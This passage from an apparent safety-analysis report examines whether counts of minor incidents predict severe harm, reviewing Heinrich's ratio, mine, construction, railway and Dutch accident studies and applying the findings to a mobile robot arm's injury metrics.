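| Count | Top category | Lesser injuries | Events without injury |
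|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Major injury | 29 | 300 |
| Bird, Lukens Steel, 1959–65 | Disabling injury | 100 | 500 (property damage only) |
| Bird, 297 companies, 1969 | Major injury | 10 | 630 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | Major injury | 19 | 175 |
| Tye, 1975 | Fatal injury | 53 | 480 |
| British oil production | Reportable injury | 4 | 126 |
| British hospital | Reportable injury | 10 | 195 |
| British construction | Reportable injury | 56 | 3,569 |

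A company that had logged 10,000 events without injury would predict about 79 reportable injuries from the oil ratio and about 3 from the construction ratio. A 1991 study of confined spaces found a more extreme ratio, with only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, presumably because hazards such as toxic gas seldom cause only minor injuries.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

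Some of these ratios differ because researchers counted different things. Rebbitt lists Tye's top category as deaths, but it probably also included serious injuries. A ratio of 53 lesser injuries per death is hard to believe, since British surveys from the 1990s found thousands per death.

Data from those surveys can show how much the threshold matters. For each death in 1990, there were 280 major injuries, 1,320 injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days, and 1,975 minor ones. In 1995–96 the figures were 207, 1,402 and 2,754. The next table gives the resulting number of lesser injuries per severe one under three definitions of "severe".

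| What counts as severe | Ratio in 1990 | Ratio in 1995–96 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3,575 | 4,363 | +22% |
| Death or major injury | 11.7 | 20.0 | +70% |
| Death, major injury or at least three days off work | 1.2 | 1.7 | +39% |

Moving the threshold for the top category changes the 1990 ratio almost 3,000-fold for the same accidents. That is far more than the differences between industries, so comparing ratios with different top categories cannot show whether one workplace is more dangerous than another. The count in the bottom category depends just as much on its threshold. If an update to the mobile arm's software lowered the force at which it logs a contact from 50 newtons to 20, the count of minor incidents would rise sharply while the danger stayed the same.

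Differences in definitions do not explain all the variation in these ratios, however. The three British industries in the earlier table use the same top category, yet their lesser injuries per reportable injury differ 14-fold. Rebbitt also cites American figures in which total injuries and illnesses per lost-workday case ranged from 1.38 to 2.70 across industries. These totals include the lost-workday case itself. Without it, the range is 0.38 to 1.70, a more than fourfold difference. Uneven reporting may explain some of the remaining variation, and a robot maker would have the same trouble separating real differences from differences in reporting.

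The change over time is even harder to reconcile with a fixed ratio. Using the 1990 ratio to predict deaths and major injuries from the lesser injuries of 1995–96 would have given a figure 70% too high. The reverse prediction, applying the later ratio to the earlier year, would have been about 40% too low, and underestimating severe harm is the dangerous error in a safety demonstration.

### Emergency patients, medication errors and road accidents

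*Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that hospitals, too, would like to judge safety measures by counting harmless medication errors instead of the rare harmful ones. In *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?*, Gallivan and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with thought experiments and then with data.

Their first thought experiment is a game of Russian roulette. One of the revolver's six chambers holds a live cartridge, two hold blanks and three are empty. Over many games, deaths, powder burns and escapes without injury occur in the ratio 1:2:3. Someone then tries to make the game safer by removing one of the blanks, which changes the ratio to 1:1:4. Burns fall by half, but deaths stay as common as before because the blanks are a hazard with a conversion probability of zero.

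The second concerns newborn babies whom doctors sort by weight into normal, underweight and grossly underweight. Since weight varies continuously, doctors could get any ratio between the three groups by moving the two cut-off points. The same is true of any continuous measure of harm. Let F(x) be the share of incidents with harm no greater than x. To put 90% of incidents in the lowest class and 9% in the middle one, an analyst sets the first cut-off where F(x) = 0.90 and the second where F(x) = 0.99. The analyst's choice of cut-offs produces the 90:9:1 ratio, so the ratio is not evidence about how accidents work.

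Gallivan and colleagues displayed the data on a triangle plot. If a record divides incidents into three levels of severity, the three shares add up to 1, so one point inside an equilateral triangle can represent all three. The closer the point is to a corner, the larger the share of that corner's category. If the ratio between the levels were fixed, the points for different records would coincide, apart from random error.

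They did not coincide for patients at an emergency department. The outcomes varied widely with the type of accident, and self-inflicted gunshot wounds had an especially high share of deaths. This is a weak objection to Heinrich's later editions, which applied the ratio to accidents of the same kind, but it counts against using one ratio for a robot with very different hazards.

The researchers also plotted 11 studies of medication errors in hospitals, excluding any that relied on voluntary reports from staff. The 95% confidence region for the overall average did not overlap the region for any individual study, so applying the average ratio to any one of these hospitals would have produced an error larger than chance could explain. Gallivan and colleagues acknowledge that the studies may have graded severity differently, but the ratio would then depend on who did the grading and still not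 be constant.

Their best test used police records of road accidents in Great Britain from 1993 to 2003, which had standard definitions and very large counts. The ratio drifted steadily in one direction from year to year, although the points lay so close together that it seemed stable until they were viewed on a larger scale. The share of fatal accidents stayed about the same, while that of serious ones fell and that of minor ones rose. Random error cannot explain the drift, because the confidence regions were about as small as the symbols on the plot. A gradual change in how police classified borderline injuries might explain part of it.

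These road figures are less damaging to the triangle than Gallivan and colleagues suggest. If the share of fatal accidents barely changed over ten years, the total number of accidents would have been a fairly good guide to the number of deaths. It would have been a poor guide to serious injuries. Britain's roads also change slowly, with millions of drivers and much the same mix of vehicles from year to year. There is much less reason to expect a stable ratio in a robot fleet that receives a new learned policy every month.

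### Falling minor injuries and stubborn deaths

Manuele mainly objects that the triangle leads companies to spend their effort on the wrong accidents. He cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which collects data on American workers' injury claims. Between 1999 and 2003 claims became less frequent, but the percentage drop for claims above $50,000 was only about a fifth of that for claims below $2,000. The cost of a claim is only a rough measure of severity, and rising medical prices could push some injuries into a higher band, even though the council adjusted the figures to 2003 dollars.

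Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl made a similar argument about oil and gas in a 2010 paper for the Society of Petroleum Engineers. They found that Heinrich's original values held only for a large dataset covering a broad range of activities. Deaths in the industry had stopped falling in the previous five to eight years, while minor accidents had fallen significantly. Anderson and Denkl blamed the focus on minor accidents, but the two trends alone can't establish that cause. That would require knowing what individual companies did. Yorio and Moore, by contrast, followed individual workplaces in their study of US mines.

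DNV, the Norwegian safety company that bought Bird's training institute in 1991, later argued against the triangle. In a 2004 bulletin that Manuele quotes, it told clients that managing small incidents well makes them less frequent, but that the rate of major accidents stays the same or rises slightly.

Some practitioners had reached this view from their own accident records. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Michael Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, recalled that he and his colleagues noticed in the late 1980s that the exposures that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. When they told senior managers, belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier". James Howe, formerly of the United Auto Workers union, said that some companies with award-winning injury rates had suffered some of the worst catastrophes of the previous decade. Petersen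 co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, but in 2001 he wrote that severe accidents arise from different circumstances than minor ones, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Preventing Major Losses*.

These are recollections and selected cases, and a few catastrophes at companies with low injury rates would be unsurprising even if low rates did reduce the risk. The point about sprains still applies easily to robots. If a worker strains their back lifting boxes that the mobile arm dropped, the injury count goes up, but the strain doesn't indicate whether the arm will topple.

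Manuele makes an exception for accidents that involve a source of high energy, such as electrical contacts and the operation of powered mobile equipment. He thinks that frequent accidents of this kind may predict severe ones. A loaded mobile arm is powered mobile equipment, so its hard stops and near-topplings would qualify, but an empty gripper brushing a sleeve probably would not.

### What Heinrich may have meant

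Heinrich's defenders say that his critics take the numbers too literally. Bob LoMastro, an electrical safety trainer, told Safety+Health that the ratio was never meant as statistical data, and that the larger message was that people have earlier chances to correct the hazard behind most big accidents. Paul Difford replied to Manuele in 2012 that nobody had produced evidence that Heinrich was wrong. According to Rebbitt, though, Difford doubts that all incidents share causes and that cutting minor injuries reduces major ones in proportion, and he thinks no universal ratio would apply to a specific company. A company that wants to rely on the ratio still needs evidence for it, although Difford is right that missing files do not prove it false.

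Busch's master's thesis at Lund University, *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (2019), examined how a group of contemporary safety writers discuss Heinrich. These writers urge investigators to ask why a worker's actions made sense at the time, but Busch found that they rarely asked this about Heinrich and that they attributed claims to him without good support. In a later book, *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, Busch rejected another writer's proposal to abandon the triangle.

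Heinrich's followers may have made the proportional-reduction claim stronger than he did. Manuele traces it to Heinrich's books, but in the passages he quotes, Heinrich says only that minor injuries offer clues and that minor and major accidents mostly have the same causes. Bird and his colleague George Germain made the claim explicitly in *Practical Loss Control Leadership*, writing that preventing near misses and minor incidents would reduce serious ones proportionally. The common-cause claim is harder to excuse as a misreading of Heinrich, who wrote that the main causes of no-injury accidents and major injuries are "in average cases, identical".

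The words "in average cases" also suggest a more charitable reading of the ratio. Perhaps each kind of accident has its own chance of causing a major injury, and 1 in 330 was Heinrich's estimate of the average. Manuele's construction worker would then not be a counterexample, because falls from the tenth floor could be far deadlier than average and slips on a wet floor far less deadly. This reading would also fit the wide spread between industries. But an average over accidents in American factories in the 1920s would not show how likely a toppling robot is to crush someone's leg.

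A pyramid can still describe one organisation's own record, even without a ratio that holds everywhere. Rebbitt suggests that each company work out its usual ratios from past data, update them over a rolling 12 months and investigate when they move outside their normal range. Suppose the mobile arm normally has 50 light contacts for each bruise, but one warehouse reports only 5. Staff there may not be reporting the light contacts, or the arm may be hitting people harder.

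## Studies that follow workplaces over time

Counts of minor incidents could be useful to a robot maker even if there is no fixed ratio between minor incidents and deaths. If workplaces with more minor incidents go on to have more deaths, the company could rank its sites by danger and slow the robots down at the worst ones. This claim is much weaker than Heinrich's 300:29:1 ratio, and researchers can test it by comparing workplaces' minor incidents in one year with their deaths in the next.

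### Thirteen years of American mines

Yorio and Moore followed mines in the United States over time. These mines must by law report injuries and certain dangerous events to the federal mine regulator. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presented the results for the mining industry and added a breakdown of causes.

The data cover 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. (Moore and colleagues give 27,466, but the counts by mine type add up to 27,446.) In that time 772 miners died, 29 of them in the 2010 disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine. To keep such disasters from dominating the results, the researchers recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a given year. This left 668 fatal events in roughly 215,000 years of mine operation, or about one per 300 mine-years.

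They divided the other events into four classes. Permanently disabling injuries were the most serious, followed by lost-time injuries, which led to days off or restricted work. Reportable injuries needed more than first aid but led to no lost working time. The last class, near misses, covered only events on a list set by law, such as unplanned roof falls, explosions, failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes. A dropped tool that just missed someone did not count. As a result, the record contains fewer near misses (22,140) than lost-time injuries (99,643), and the bottom of the triangle is narrower than the middle.

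Yorio and Moore used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If p is the probability that a mine has a fatal event in a given year, and n is the number of incidents of one class in the year before, the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bn

The odds of a fatal event are p/(1 − p). Each additional incident multiplies these odds by e^b, the odds ratio. Because fatal events are rare, it multiplies the probability by almost the same factor. Yorio and Moore fitted this model separately for each class, then a fifth model that included all four classes and the logarithm of the hours worked.

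| Incident in the previous year | Number in the record | Odds ratio, unadjusted (95% interval) | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours and other classes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Lost-time injury | 99,643 | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

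Before adjustment, all four classes predicted deaths. After adjustment, only disabling injuries and near misses remained statistically significant, and their effects were much smaller.

### Why the adjustment matters so much

A mine with 500 workers will usually have more bruises and more deaths than a mine with five, even if each hour of work is equally dangerous at both. The unadjusted model includes this effect of size. The adjusted model compares mines with the same number of hours worked to test whether those with more incidents still have more deaths. In that model, doubling the hours raises the estimated odds of a fatal event by about 70%.

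Simple averages also show the effect of mine size. Mines that were about to have a fatal event averaged 1.76 near misses in the previous year, almost 15 times the 0.12 at other mines. Per 200,000 hours worked, the averages were 1.21 and 0.18, a ratio of about 7. For lost-time injuries, adjusting for hours worked lowers the ratio from about 10 to about 2.

Moore and colleagues treat the two models as upper and lower bounds because longer hours also produce more minor incidents, so adjusting for hours may remove part of the relationship they want to measure. The bounds are not strict, since neither model adjusts for other differences between mines. The adjusted figures matter more to a robot maker, which knows how many hours its robots have run and wants to know what the incidents add to that.

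The fifth model also included all four classes of incident at once. Mines with many lost-time injuries tend to have many reportable ones too, which makes it hard for a model to separate their effects. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (*Lagging or leading?*, 2020) analysed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and tested each class separately, adjusting only for hours. In these separate tests, lost-time injuries had a significant odds ratio of 1.02 and reportable injuries one of 1.04. Near misses had an odds ratio of 1.03, but disabling injuries were no longer significant.

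Near misses were therefore the only class that predicted deaths in both studies after adjustment for hours. The second study only partly checks the first, because their data overlap from 2006 to 2012. The effect is small. With an odds ratio of 1.02 per near miss, ten more near misses raise the odds of a fatal event by about 22%, from roughly 1 in 300 to 1 in 250. Near-miss counts could help an inspector decide which mines to visit first, but they don't show that any particular mine is safe.

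### How many near misses equal one disabling injury

Both papers on the 2000–2012 data state that about 83 near misses have the same effect on the probability of a death as one disabling injury. This figure appears to come from dividing 6.63, the odds ratio for one disabling injury, by 0.08, the increase in the odds from one near miss. But odds ratios multiply in a logistic model, so the right number is the n for which 1.08ⁿ = 6.63, which is ln 6.63 / ln 1.08, or about 25.

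The adjusted odds ratios give a ratio of about 16 (ln 1.37 / ln 1.02). Both figures compare how strongly two kinds of event predict deaths, whereas a severity ratio like Heinrich's compares how often events occur. The same record contains about 14 near misses for each disabling injury and 33 for each fatal event.

The odds ratios do not fall steadily as injuries become less serious either. Before adjustment, a reportable injury predicted deaths more strongly than a lost-time injury, which is more serious. Yorio and Moore found a more regular pattern when they grouped mines by the total days of lost or restricted work in a year. After adjustment for hours, the odds of a fatal event in the next year were 1.75 times as high at mines with 17 to 100 such days as at mines with none, and 2.69 times as high at mines with more than 100. Mines with 1 to 16 days showed no clear difference from mines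 with none. However, Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several and seeing where the effect changed, which would make the pattern look more regular than it is.

They also grouped mines by the average number of days lost per incident, which doesn't necessarily rise with the number of incidents. Mines that averaged more than 10 days had 1.64 times the odds of a fatal event, again after adjustment for hours. This is a reason for robot makers to log how hard each contact was as well as the number of contacts.

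### Which near misses predicted deaths

The causes that Moore and colleagues recorded help to explain why near misses predicted deaths better than most injuries did. The table shows the shares for some of the main causes, and its last column uses those shares to estimate the number of lost-time injuries per death.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of lost-time injuries | Share of near misses | Lost-time injuries per death |
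|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% | about 45 |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | under 0.3% | about 80 |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 24.7% | under 0.3% | about 330 |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% | about 50 |
| Handling material | under 1.4% | 33.7% | under 0.3% | over 3,000 |
| Hoisting | under 1.4% | under 0.8% | 13.5% | not calculable |

Roof falls and hoisting failures made up 87% of the near misses. These events release a great deal of energy, and Yorio and Moore note that the roof falls could easily have killed someone in slightly different circumstances. Material handling and slips caused 58% of lost-time injuries but a much smaller share of deaths. The near misses in this study were therefore more like a loaded mobile arm lifting two wheels off the floor than an empty gripper brushing a sleeve, and the results give little support for counting such minor contacts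 as precursors of severe harm.

The table is also strong evidence against using one ratio for different hazards. Lost-time injuries per death ranged from about 45 for powered haulage (which includes trucks and conveyors) to over 3,000 for handling material, in the same mines and under the same definitions. The ratio for near misses varied even more. There were about 240 harmless roof falls for each death from a roof fall, but powered haulage had fewer than one recorded near miss per death, with about 95 near misses and more than 200 deaths. This is presumably mainly because the law does not require mines to report a truck that narrowly misses a worker.

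Powered haulage was the largest cause of death in the mines, but the near-miss record barely covered it. This gap matters for robots because a mobile arm carrying boxes past people poses a hazard more like powered haulage than a roof fall. A robot maker that logged only topplings and dropped boxes would have a similar gap in its record of incidents that could lead to someone being pinned against a rack.

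Given the high share of roof falls, the link between near misses and deaths may also reflect the type of mine. Roof falls happen in underground mines, while 46% of the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which are normally open pits. The adjusted model did not include the type of mine. If underground mining kills more people per hour, near misses would predict deaths because mines with many of them are more likely to be underground, even if a bad year for roof falls at one mine did not predict a more dangerous year to come.

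Yorio and colleagues also found a link in the other direction. In the year after a fatal event, a mine reported 67% more near misses than would otherwise be expected, while injuries did not rise significantly. They suggest that miners become much more likely to report near misses after a death. That is plausible, but a lasting difference between underground and surface mines could produce the same pattern.

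A company comparing two versions of its software needs to know why near misses and deaths are correlated, though this may not matter when it is choosing which warehouses to inspect. Counts of near-topplings might identify the most dangerous warehouses, because mobile arms carry the heaviest boxes there, but still be a poor way to tell whether an update makes the arms safer. Yorio and Moore concluded that if a mine reduces its minor incidents, "a decline of an unknown proportion should be expected" in severe ones. This goes beyond their data, because they observed which mines had more incidents and did not test what happens when a mine reduces them.

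### A study that found no link

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, reached a very different conclusion about construction. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, or that lead to lost or restricted work, per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. American companies use the rate to choose contractors and judge managers, although it counts a cut with four stitches the same as a death.

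They first object that the recordable injury rate is very imprecise. If a company has one recordable injury in 200,000 hours, its rate is 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. A company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4 and one with 24 in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8, yet the difference could easily be due to chance. A company with a rate of 1.0 would need about 300 million hours to narrow the interval to between 0.95 and 1.05.

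This objection applies less to minor robot incidents, because they are far more frequent than recordable injuries. Those 300 million hours would include about 1,500 recordable injuries, while a fleet that logs a light contact every 100 hours would record 1,500 contacts in 150,000 hours.

Hallowell and colleagues also reported "no discernible association" between the recordable rate and deaths. They inferred that recordable injuries and deaths have different causes. Ten construction companies supplied monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked. The data cover 17 years according to the paper's summary, but 15 years and 3.26 trillion hours according to its description of the method.

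The total of 3.26 trillion hours cannot be right, because working that many hours over 15 years would take about 109 million full-time employees, or nearly 11 million per company. "Trillion" may be a mistake for "billion", which would give a plausible average of about 11,000 employees per company. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021), published in a peer-reviewed journal, also gives the total in trillions. Both versions cite a 2020 doctoral dissertation by co-author Rico Salas for the details of the analysis.

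The number of hours matters because a study with few deaths can easily miss a real association. Neither version gives the number of deaths, the estimated effect size or its confidence interval. At 10 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year, roughly the average for American construction, 3.26 billion hours would include about 160 deaths. The mine study had 668 fatal events and still found only small effects after adjusting for hours.

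Noise in the recordable rate makes the problem worse. Hallowell and colleagues estimated that the rate is 96–98% random. If that means 3% of the variation in the logarithm of the recorded rate reflects real differences in danger, then a month with twice the usual recorded rate would, on average, have a true rate only about 2% higher (2^0.03 ≈ 1.02). Even if deaths rose in exact proportion to the true rate, detecting such a small difference between high-rate and low-rate months would require data on tens of thousands of deaths. Averaging over several years would reduce the noise but leave only a few data points from ten companies.

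The study is therefore good evidence that a company cannot judge its risk of deaths from a few months of recordable injuries. It is weak evidence that deaths and recordable injuries are unrelated, and even weaker evidence that they have different causes.

### When fewer injuries go with more deaths

Other researchers have found that deaths are more common where or when fewer injuries are recorded. In *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) compared the two separately for Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. The relationship was negative, and in construction it was statistically significant. The construction death rate also rose as the volume of building work declined.

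Saloniemi and Oksanen took this to support the view that different types of accidents have different causes, but warned that social factors influence which non-fatal accidents enter the statistics. In a slump, for example, workers who fear for their jobs may be less willing to report a sprain. The study covers only 15 years of national figures, which cannot show whether the building sites with the fewest injuries were the ones where people died.

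Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, found a similar pattern in construction across 24 American states from 1996 to 2014. States with higher rates of injuries that led to lost or restricted work tended to have lower death rates (correlation −0.37). Georgia's employers reported half the injury rate of Wisconsin's, but their death rate was 2.5 times as high. With only 24 states, the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although it was about −0.45 in each half of the period.

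Mendeloff and Gray point out that if deaths and minor injuries merely had different causes, the correlation between them should be close to zero, not negative. They think that employers in some states are more likely to suppress injury reports and also tend to do less to prevent accidents. Because deaths are much harder to hide, those states would report fewer injuries but more deaths. Compensation rules also matter, with reported injury rates 30–40% lower in states where injured workers wait seven days for benefits than in states where they wait three.

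Suppose one warehouse has 100 minor incidents a year and another has 50. If staff report 20% of them at the first and 80% at the second, the records will contain 20 and 40 incidents, making the more dangerous warehouse look safer. A mobile arm that logs its own contacts would avoid much of this bias if every site used the same sensors and thresholds. Staff would still need to report events that the robot failed to detect, such as a person jumping out of its way.

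An earlier study of American construction suggests that comparing accidents of the same kind also helps. Mendeloff and Burns (2013), in *States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa*, found correlations of −0.30 to −0.70 between states' fatal and non-fatal injury rates when they included many kinds of accidents. The negative correlation was much weaker when they compared only fatal and non-fatal falls from height. Perhaps employers find it harder to hide injuries from such falls, or perhaps mixing hazards distorted the overall comparison.

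Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from what they counted. The mine near misses were dangerous events that mines had to report by law, while the construction studies relied on injuries that were often slight and, at least in the state comparisons, easy to leave unrecorded. The studies also compared different units. A relationship between states or years can be the reverse of the one between individual workplaces, because reporting habits and the kind of work also vary between states and years.

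A robot maker could avoid some of these problems by repeating the mine study with its own fleet, using automatic logs and counting each hazard separately. But if its robots met the target of one severe injury per 10 million hours, 100,000 of them would have to run continuously for more than seven years before there were as many severe injuries as the mine study had fatal events.

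## Comparing the causes of minor and severe accidents

The mine study found that dangerous events and deaths tend to happen at the same mines, but it did not establish whether they have the same causes. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, complained that researchers had confused these two questions for decades, and illustrated the difference with a level crossing. A train might hit a car because the car's driver tried to beat the train, fell asleep or saw no warning lights. How badly people are hurt depends on other things, such as the train's speed, the car's weight and the number of passengers, so shared causes do not determine the severity ratio.

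### How researchers compare causes

To test the common-cause claim, researchers collect accident reports of different severity and assign causes to each from a fixed list. They then calculate each cause's share of the total at each level of severity. If pₖ is the share of cause k among minor incidents and qₖ its share among severe ones, the claim predicts that pₖ = qₖ for every cause, apart from random error. A simple measure of the disagreement is

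D = ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if minor and severe events have no causes in common.

In an early comparison of 50,000 accidents, Heinrich found that major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury had very similar causes. But he gave each accident only one cause and, according to Wright, seems to have chosen them all himself. The fifth edition of his book, published in 1980, rejected the idea that minor and severe accidents have similar causes. It reported that handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities.

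Wright objects that these are types of accident, not causes. A worker might drop a crate because of poor training, a broken hoist or a rushed schedule, and any of these could also lead to an electric shock. The objection is fair, but the figures still matter to a robot maker because they imply that an injury from handling materials was only about a quarter as likely as the average injury to kill or totally disable the worker.

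### Fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finland

Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1992), in *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, studied 99 serious accidents at the scene, 20 of them fatal. According to Wright, the researchers assigned each accident an average of about 12 factors from a set of 14, and two independent raters agreed 79% of the time. Work habits made up 17% of the factors in non-fatal accidents and 11% in fatal ones. Organisational factors made up 7% and 11% respectively. The researchers concluded that the results favoured the view that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes.

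The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The study used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is meant for quantities with a natural order, such as weight, and causes have no such order. A chi-squared test, which suits categories better, also shows a significant difference in the published percentages, but it assumes that the 1,189 factors are independent, although they come from only 99 accidents.

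The study also compared severe accidents with even more severe ones. Its non-fatal group included some events that only had an obvious potential to be serious, but no ordinary bruises or scratches. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether minor incidents have the same causes as deaths.

### Near misses and injuries on British railways

Wright's own study covered 240 incidents at one British railway company, of which 17 injured or killed someone, 25 caused only damage and 198 were near misses. In many of them, a train passed a red signal. Wright assigned causes to these incidents 750 times in total, using a list of 21 causes in four broad groups. In a check on 14 incidents, two raters agreed on 78% of the causes. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) later described a comparison of this kind at one British railway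 company.

The table gives each group's share of the causes, calculated from the average number of causes per incident.

| Group of causes | Injury or death | Damage only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Front-line staff, such as inattention or breaking a rule | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Training, maintenance and contact with managers | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Organisation, such as procedures, design and culture | 24% | 27% | 25% |

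None of the four groups differed significantly between severity levels. Of the 21 specific causes, only three did: errors from lack of knowledge, poor training and poor procedures. All three were more common in incidents that hurt someone. Wright concluded that the study gave "qualified support" to the common-cause claim.

That conclusion depends partly on the test, which treated the causes as the same unless the data clearly contradicted this. A small sample therefore made the conclusion more likely. Equipment's share was almost three times as large in near misses as in injuries, but the difference was not significant. Wright used a stricter threshold than usual because she was making several comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the four groups would have differed significantly.

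Uneven investigation could have created differences as well as hidden them. The company held a formal inquiry into all 17 injury incidents but only 11 of the 198 near misses. Information on most of the other near misses came from a manager's interview with the driver or a confidential report by staff. Wright compared shares because deeper inquiries find more causes, but comparing shares cannot remove the bias if deeper inquiries are especially good at finding certain causes. Poor training and poor procedures seem like causes that a formal inquiry would find and a driver's report would miss.

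A later study, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), compared only cases in which Dutch trains passed red signals. It found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. One would expect this if the track layout largely determines whether a driver's mistake, such as a lapse of attention, leads to a collision.

### Broad categories make causes look alike

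Whether minor and severe accidents appear to share causes can depend on how broadly researchers describe those causes. Suppose a mobile robot arm bruises one worker's shin because its base failed to slow at a blind corner, and crushes another worker's leg because it braked hard while holding a heavy box far out. The movements that caused the injuries differ, and so do the missing safeguards, which were a speed limit at corners and a speed limit for heavy loads. But if the company had tested its software too little before both accidents, an investigator could give "inadequate testing" as the cause of each.

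Merging categories can reduce D but never increase it, because differences in opposite directions cancel. In the Finnish data, D is about 0.14 when all 14 factors are kept separate. The next table merges them into five groups.

| Merged group | Fatal accidents | Non-fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's perception, habits and other traits | 28% | 34% |
| Co-workers, foremen and customers | 8% | 7% |
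| Organisation and planning | 16% | 13% |
| Equipment, materials, clothing and workspace | 44% | 41% |
| Weather and other | 4% | 4% |

D falls to about 0.065, less than half its previous value, even though the accidents are the same. If all the causes were put in a single category, "human or technical failure", D would be zero.

A finding that minor and severe accidents share poor management as a cause is weak support for using one to measure the other. The finding may still help prevention, since better management could reduce both. But to estimate the effect of a software update, a company needs to identify causes specific enough that the update could change some without changing others.

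Describing what people were doing can also make accidents look alike. Wright reviews a 1987 study by Lozada-Larsen and Laughery of 408 major and 6,435 minor injuries at a Shell site in Texas. Workers had been assembling or dismantling equipment before 29% of the major injuries and 28% of the minor ones. The two researchers took such similarities as support for the idea that major and minor injuries have identical causes, but knowing what a worker was doing doesn't explain what went wrong.

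### Dutch accidents sorted by hazard

A database called Storybuilder avoids some of these problems by sorting accidents by hazard before their causes are examined. *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) used it to analyse about 23,000 accidents that the Dutch Labour Inspectorate had investigated. Employers had to report an accident if it caused death, permanent injury or admission to hospital, which is close to the definition of severe harm used for the mobile arm. These accidents made up about 1% of all accidents at work.

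Storybuilder has 36 bow-tie diagrams, one for each hazard, such as falling from a ladder or touching a machine's moving parts. The event that releases the hazard, such as a vehicle striking someone, is in the middle of the diagram. The safeguards that should have prevented it are on the left, and those that limit the injury are on the right. For each failed safeguard, the analyst records whether people failed to provide, use, maintain or monitor it, and up to three management failures that led to this. If the investigation report doesn't identify something, the analyst enters "unknown".

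The trends differed greatly between hazards. The number of victims fell by about 49 a year, but nine of the 36 hazards accounted for 47 of the 49. Injuries from moving machine parts and falls from scaffolds became less common. Accidents in which falling objects or moving vehicles hit people did not decline significantly, and those that trapped someone between a machine and another object increased. A mobile arm can drop boxes, drive into people and pin them against racks, so the decline in total victims would have been a poor guide to its main hazards.

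The number of victims per death was much steadier, at 25 in the first three years and 28 in the last three, and chance could explain the difference. A severity ratio can therefore stay stable while the mix of hazards changes greatly, and its stability doesn't show that one hazard can serve as a proxy for another.

In a 2015 analysis, Bellamy argued that smaller accidents can help prevent major ones if both involve the same type of hazard. The ratio of minor to severe accidents differs too much between hazards for a count that combines them to be useful, as the mine study's table of causes also suggests. But the smaller accidents can reveal which safeguards fail.

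Bellamy (2018), in *The use of the STORYBUILDER database*, gives an example from a separate set of Dutch chemical accidents. Eighteen records involved a failure to control a chemical reaction, and three of these also involved a failure to control temperature. An accident at Shell's Moerdijk plant involved the same two failures. An engineer could have learned from the other cases that both safeguards can fail, although 18 records are too few to estimate how often they fail together.

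Bellamy also compared 64 refinery accidents in a European database of major accidents with 118 accidents at Dutch chemical sites. Only around a tenth of the Dutch chemical accidents in Storybuilder are serious enough for the European database. The shares of 18 types of safeguard failure in the two sets had a correlation of 0.85. This gives some support to the claim that minor and severe accidents involving the same hazard have common causes. However, the sites and years also differed, and a high correlation still allows large differences for individual types of failure. One type made up 2% of one set and 10% of the other.

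### Severity and energy

Physical energy is a simple explanation of why some hazards kill more often than others. In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) cite earlier research that linked a hazard's energy to the most likely injury. Below 500 joules, that injury needs only first aid. Between 500 and 1,500 joules it needs medical treatment, and above 1,500 joules it is serious or fatal. Hand cuts involve little energy, so a record of them is of little use for predicting falls or crushing.

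Suppose the mobile arm weighs 400 kilograms. The energy of a moving mass is ½mv², and the energy released by a fall is mgh.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| A 5-kilogram gripper brushes a sleeve at 0.5 metres per second | Under 1 joule |
| The whole robot bumps into someone at 1 metre per second | 200 joules |
| A 20-kilogram box falls 1.5 metres | About 290 joules |
| The robot topples and its centre of mass drops 50 centimetres | About 1,960 joules |

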